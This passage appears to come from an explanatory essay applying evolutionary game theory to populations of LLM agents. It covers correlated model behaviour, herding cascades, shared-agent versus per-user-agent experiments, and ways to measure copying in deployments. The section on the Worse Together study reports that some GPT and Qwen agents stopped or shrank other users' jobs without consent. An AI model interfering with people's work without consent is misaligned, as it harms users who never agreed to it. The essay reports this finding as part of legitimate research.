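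AI agents sometimes don't copy each other. Gupta and colleagues built two versions of their resource game. In one, rule-based agents copy a peer's harvesting effort and other settings with the Fermi probability. In the other, LLM agents only read about their peers' results and then decide what to do. The LLM version has no copying probability for a researcher to set, and Gupta and colleagues note that its outcome depends partly on the model's tendencies and the wording of the prompts.

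### Agreement without influence

In the models, each agent's chance decisions are independent of the others', so accidental defections largely cancel out in a big population. Copies of the same language model share their training and often most of their prompt, so they may make the same mistake at the same time.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the effect. If the unexplained part of each agent's behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, then the average over N agents has variance

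(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents reduces the variation in their average that comes from independent differences, but not the variation they share. If the correlation ρ between any two agents is 0.1, the average of 100 agents varies about as much as the average of nine independent agents, and the average of a million varies about as much as the average of ten independent agents.

In Vilone and colleagues' simulations, large populations could stay divided almost indefinitely because agreement required a long run of separate accidents. But if a single cause can make most AI agents switch in the same round, such as an ambiguous message that they all read, a large population can reach agreement as quickly as a small one.

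Ross and colleagues estimated the correlation by having seven models trade in 64 market scenarios. They removed each model's response to the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. Averaging over ever more models could reduce the variance only by about half, from 0.021 to 0.010. But the scenarios also varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views, so any sensible response the models shared to these counts as correlation too.

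A shared source of information can have a stronger effect than a shared model. Ross and colleagues gave every trader in their market simulations the same eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only LLM traders, prices were five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. Without the comments, the LLM traders had kept prices closer to the true value.

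Copies of the same model also tend to agree when they can't see each other's answers. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models open questions, such as to name any city, in separate sessions with no shared memory. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, two different models 37%, and two people 14%. When the prompt rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people about 4%. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies also have trouble differing in games where two copies do best by taking different actions.

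Whether agreement between models is surprising depends on the baseline. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on a test with four options, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more. But Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same test and allowed for some questions and options being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. Their method can hide real similarity, however, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. For example, OpenAI's models looked uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated when other companies' models were included.

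Agents that act independently can agree so often that they seem to copy one another. If every agent cooperates 90% of the time regardless of the others, any two agents act alike 82% of the time. Researchers can test whether agents influence one another by running several groups that have no contact. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Their agents chose from 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. When agents couldn't see earlier recommendations, two random halves of the population gave each song almost the same share. When they could, eight separate groups running the same model developed different favourites. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of a group's first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among agents who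 chose alone did, even when the songs appeared in random order.

Shared judgement makes separate groups resemble one another, whereas influence can make the members of each group agree while the groups come to differ. Comparing groups is less informative if they end up alike, because agents may copy one another and still converge on an option that most of them already preferred. The comparison also doesn't show why agents copy. In this experiment they saw only how popular each song was, so they may have been conforming or treating popularity as a sign of quality.

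Similarity also changes the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. Two copies that always choose alike can only both cooperate or both defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) formalises a weaker version of this, in which an agent that considers defecting expects a similar agent to do the same with probability s. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.4 for defecting alone and 0.05 for mutual defection, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation expects to earn 0.05s + 1.4(1 − s) on average, which is less than 1 when s exceeds about 0.3. Agents that reason this way can sustain cooperation without a network, because cooperators expect to meet cooperators. According to the paper, however, an exact copy needs the same underlying model, technical set-up and instructions, which different users' agents will rarely have.

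### Replacement everywhere at once

Network reciprocity depends on local copying, but many AI agents can change at once. A provider can replace the model behind all its customers' agents, and Moltbook can edit its shared checklist.

A user can also copy a set-up from anywhere, such as a public ranking. If all users did so, agents that deal with each other would be no more likely than strangers to share a strategy, so clusters would not form even if the agents kept the same neighbours. The condition b/c > k would no longer apply.

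A provider that changes its model changes all its customers' agents at once. A customer whose agent alone defects gains at the others' expense, but if all the agents defect, customers are worse off on average. If its customers' agents mostly deal with one another, a provider that judges a model by its average result therefore has a reason to prefer cooperation, which no single customer has.

### Copying after one game or a hundred

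Many models give each agent its expected payoff, as if it had played many games before anyone compared results. Suppose that half of a large, well-mixed population cooperates and the payoffs are again 1, 0, 1.4 and 0.05. Cooperators earn 0.5 per game on average and defectors earn 0.725. After one game, a randomly chosen cooperator has a 25% chance of being ahead of a randomly chosen defector, which happens when the cooperator met another cooperator and the defector met another defector. After 100 games, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Users who switch after one impressive result therefore select much less strongly for defection than users who wait, even if both always copy the higher earner.

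Agents may also influence one another during the game. In the song experiment, the counts changed after every agent's turn, so copying was as fast as choosing. An agent that reads its neighbours' messages may change its strategy several times before anyone adds up its earnings. Those earnings reflect a mixture of strategies, so a user who copies the latest one may not be copying the one that produced the earnings.

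### The defenders' reply

Most of these objections assume that the AI agents themselves evolve. Defenders of the comparison reply that the equations describe social learning among users, as in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, so no agent has to reproduce.

Vallinder and Hughes argue that populations of LLM agents meet the three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The agents vary because they run different models and prompts. They transmit behaviour from an earlier model to a later one, or from one agent to another through text. Selection occurs because users and developers favour agents that do their job well. A new generation begins when some users replace an agent that is doing worse than others, or when a provider switches such an agent to a new prompt or model. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that real replacements don't happen all at once, and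 that cultural evolution allows larger changes during copying than genetic evolution does.

The reply answers the objection that AI agents have no stable interest in payoffs well. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never learned what the market paid for, but the market still changed which prompts survived. Selection needs a payoff that the user notices and acts on, even if the agent ignores it. The equations fit best when a user copies a complete set-up because of its results, runs it on the same model and leaves it unchanged until the next comparison.

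These models fit less well when users compare something other than the game's payoffs. Someone may choose an assistant for its price, speed or manner and never find out how it treats other people's agents. That user is copying without regard to payoffs in the game. If nine out of ten switches are like this and the rest follow the death-birth rule, the earlier first-order calculation gives selection a tenth as strong, with the same threshold for b/c.

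A threshold of this sort also accounts only for selection. If a model makes prompts more generous whenever it rewrites them, cooperation can rise even below the threshold, and it can fall above the threshold if rewriting makes prompts more selfish.

We can't tell which update rule a population follows from the fact that it meets the three conditions for evolution. The conditions hold under both pairwise comparison, which never favours cooperation in the donation game, and the death-birth rule, which sometimes does. We can't identify the rule from the Price equation's fit to the data either. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms as well as natural selection, and describes it as a rearranged definition of the change in an average. The equation would fit even if a provider had replaced every agent.

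### One agent for several users

The models also take the number of players as given, but users of AI can change it by letting one agent act for all of them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a queue for adding code to a shared project. Each user had their own goal, and nobody gave the agents a common one. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, with agents in the teams able to message one another.

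| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of completed jobs, relative to the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code queue | value of changes added in time, relative to the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In a fourth setting, a group order or booking, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

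These shared resources resemble those in social dilemmas, but temptation to defect doesn't explain most of what went wrong. In the budget task, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, an average of four to seven times per run, while Opus agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than other runs of the same scenario.

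Timing was a large part of the problem in the group orders. The special request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's context before the purchase in only 47–67% of cases. When it hadn't, the order met the request much less often. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without it.

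Separate agents do not necessarily do worse than a single agent. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus team's score from 71% to 95%, while the single agent scored 84% without them. In the budget task, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when an extra agent led the team and ranked jobs by value.

Besides serving everyone, the single agent had the advantage of reading all the requests in one place, and the comparison doesn't separate that advantage from the removal of conflicting interests. The experiment also provides little evidence about copying, because nobody could adopt a more successful user's set-up. But it shows that a group of agents can fail its users without anyone profiting from defection. Modelling such a failure as a Prisoner's Dilemma would point to the wrong remedy.

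### What to measure in a deployment

To estimate the probability of blind copying, q, a researcher needs a record of each decision: which actions and payoffs of other agents were in the prompt, what the agent itself had just done and earned, and what it did next. Suppose an agent sees one other agent that took a different action. It copies blindly with probability q and otherwise follows the Fermi rule. Its chance of taking over the other action is then

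q + (1 − q) / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

When the other agent earned far less, the second part is close to zero, so the chance that an agent adopts the other's action is roughly q. When both earned the same, the chance is (1 + q)/2. How steeply it rises between these points gives β, the sensitivity to payoffs. For example, if agents adopt the other's action 30% of the time when the other earned far less and 65% of the time when both earned the same, q is 0.3 by either calculation.

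That estimate is too high if the agents would sometimes have switched anyway. Suppose that 20% still switch when the researcher removes the other agent from the prompt. If agents that don't copy blindly behave as though they were alone, then

q = (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125

Logs alone can't supply the 20%, but a researcher can rerun recorded prompts with one detail changed:

| Change to the prompt | What it tests, if the agent's choices change |
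|---|---|
| Remove the other agent's action and payoff | any influence from that agent |
| Reverse its action but keep its payoff | a response to the action itself |
| Do the same for an agent that it only observes and never plays | copying or conformity, because reciprocity has no role |
| Change only the other agent's payoff | success-based copying |
| Raise only the temptation to defect | own-payoff choice |
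| Multiply every payoff by ten | a reaction to the numbers, since the incentives are the same |

On a network, a researcher can change a neighbour's payoff in the prompt without contradicting the rest of it, because that payoff also depends on agents out of view. To separate blind copying from conformity, the researcher can vary how many of the observed agents defect. Under blind copying, the agent's own defection rate should rise in a straight line, while under conformity it should jump when about half of the observed agents defect. The analysis should also account for the agent's own last move, because similar habits across agents could look like copying. In Han and colleagues' games, all five models responded more strongly to their own last move than to their partner's.

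Estimating q precisely takes many reruns. Even with 400 runs of the original prompt and 400 of the version without the other agent, rates of 30% and 20% would only narrow q to between about 5% and 20%.

β should be estimated separately for users, because a user may copy a successful set-up even if the agent copies nobody. The record should show which set-ups a user could compare, how each had performed, and which one the user chose. If users adopt a peer's set-up half the time when it earned the same as their own, and 60% of the time when it earned one unit more, β is about 0.4 under the Fermi rule. The estimate should exclude changes that a provider makes for everyone.

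A researcher can measure what happens during copying by running the original set-up and the copy against the same fixed opponents and comparing how often they cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes propose a similar test for their own experiment. Running several separate groups, as Hashemi and colleagues did, would show how much agents agree without contact. These estimates all apply to one model with one set of instructions, so the log must also record the date of every change to the model or its instructions.
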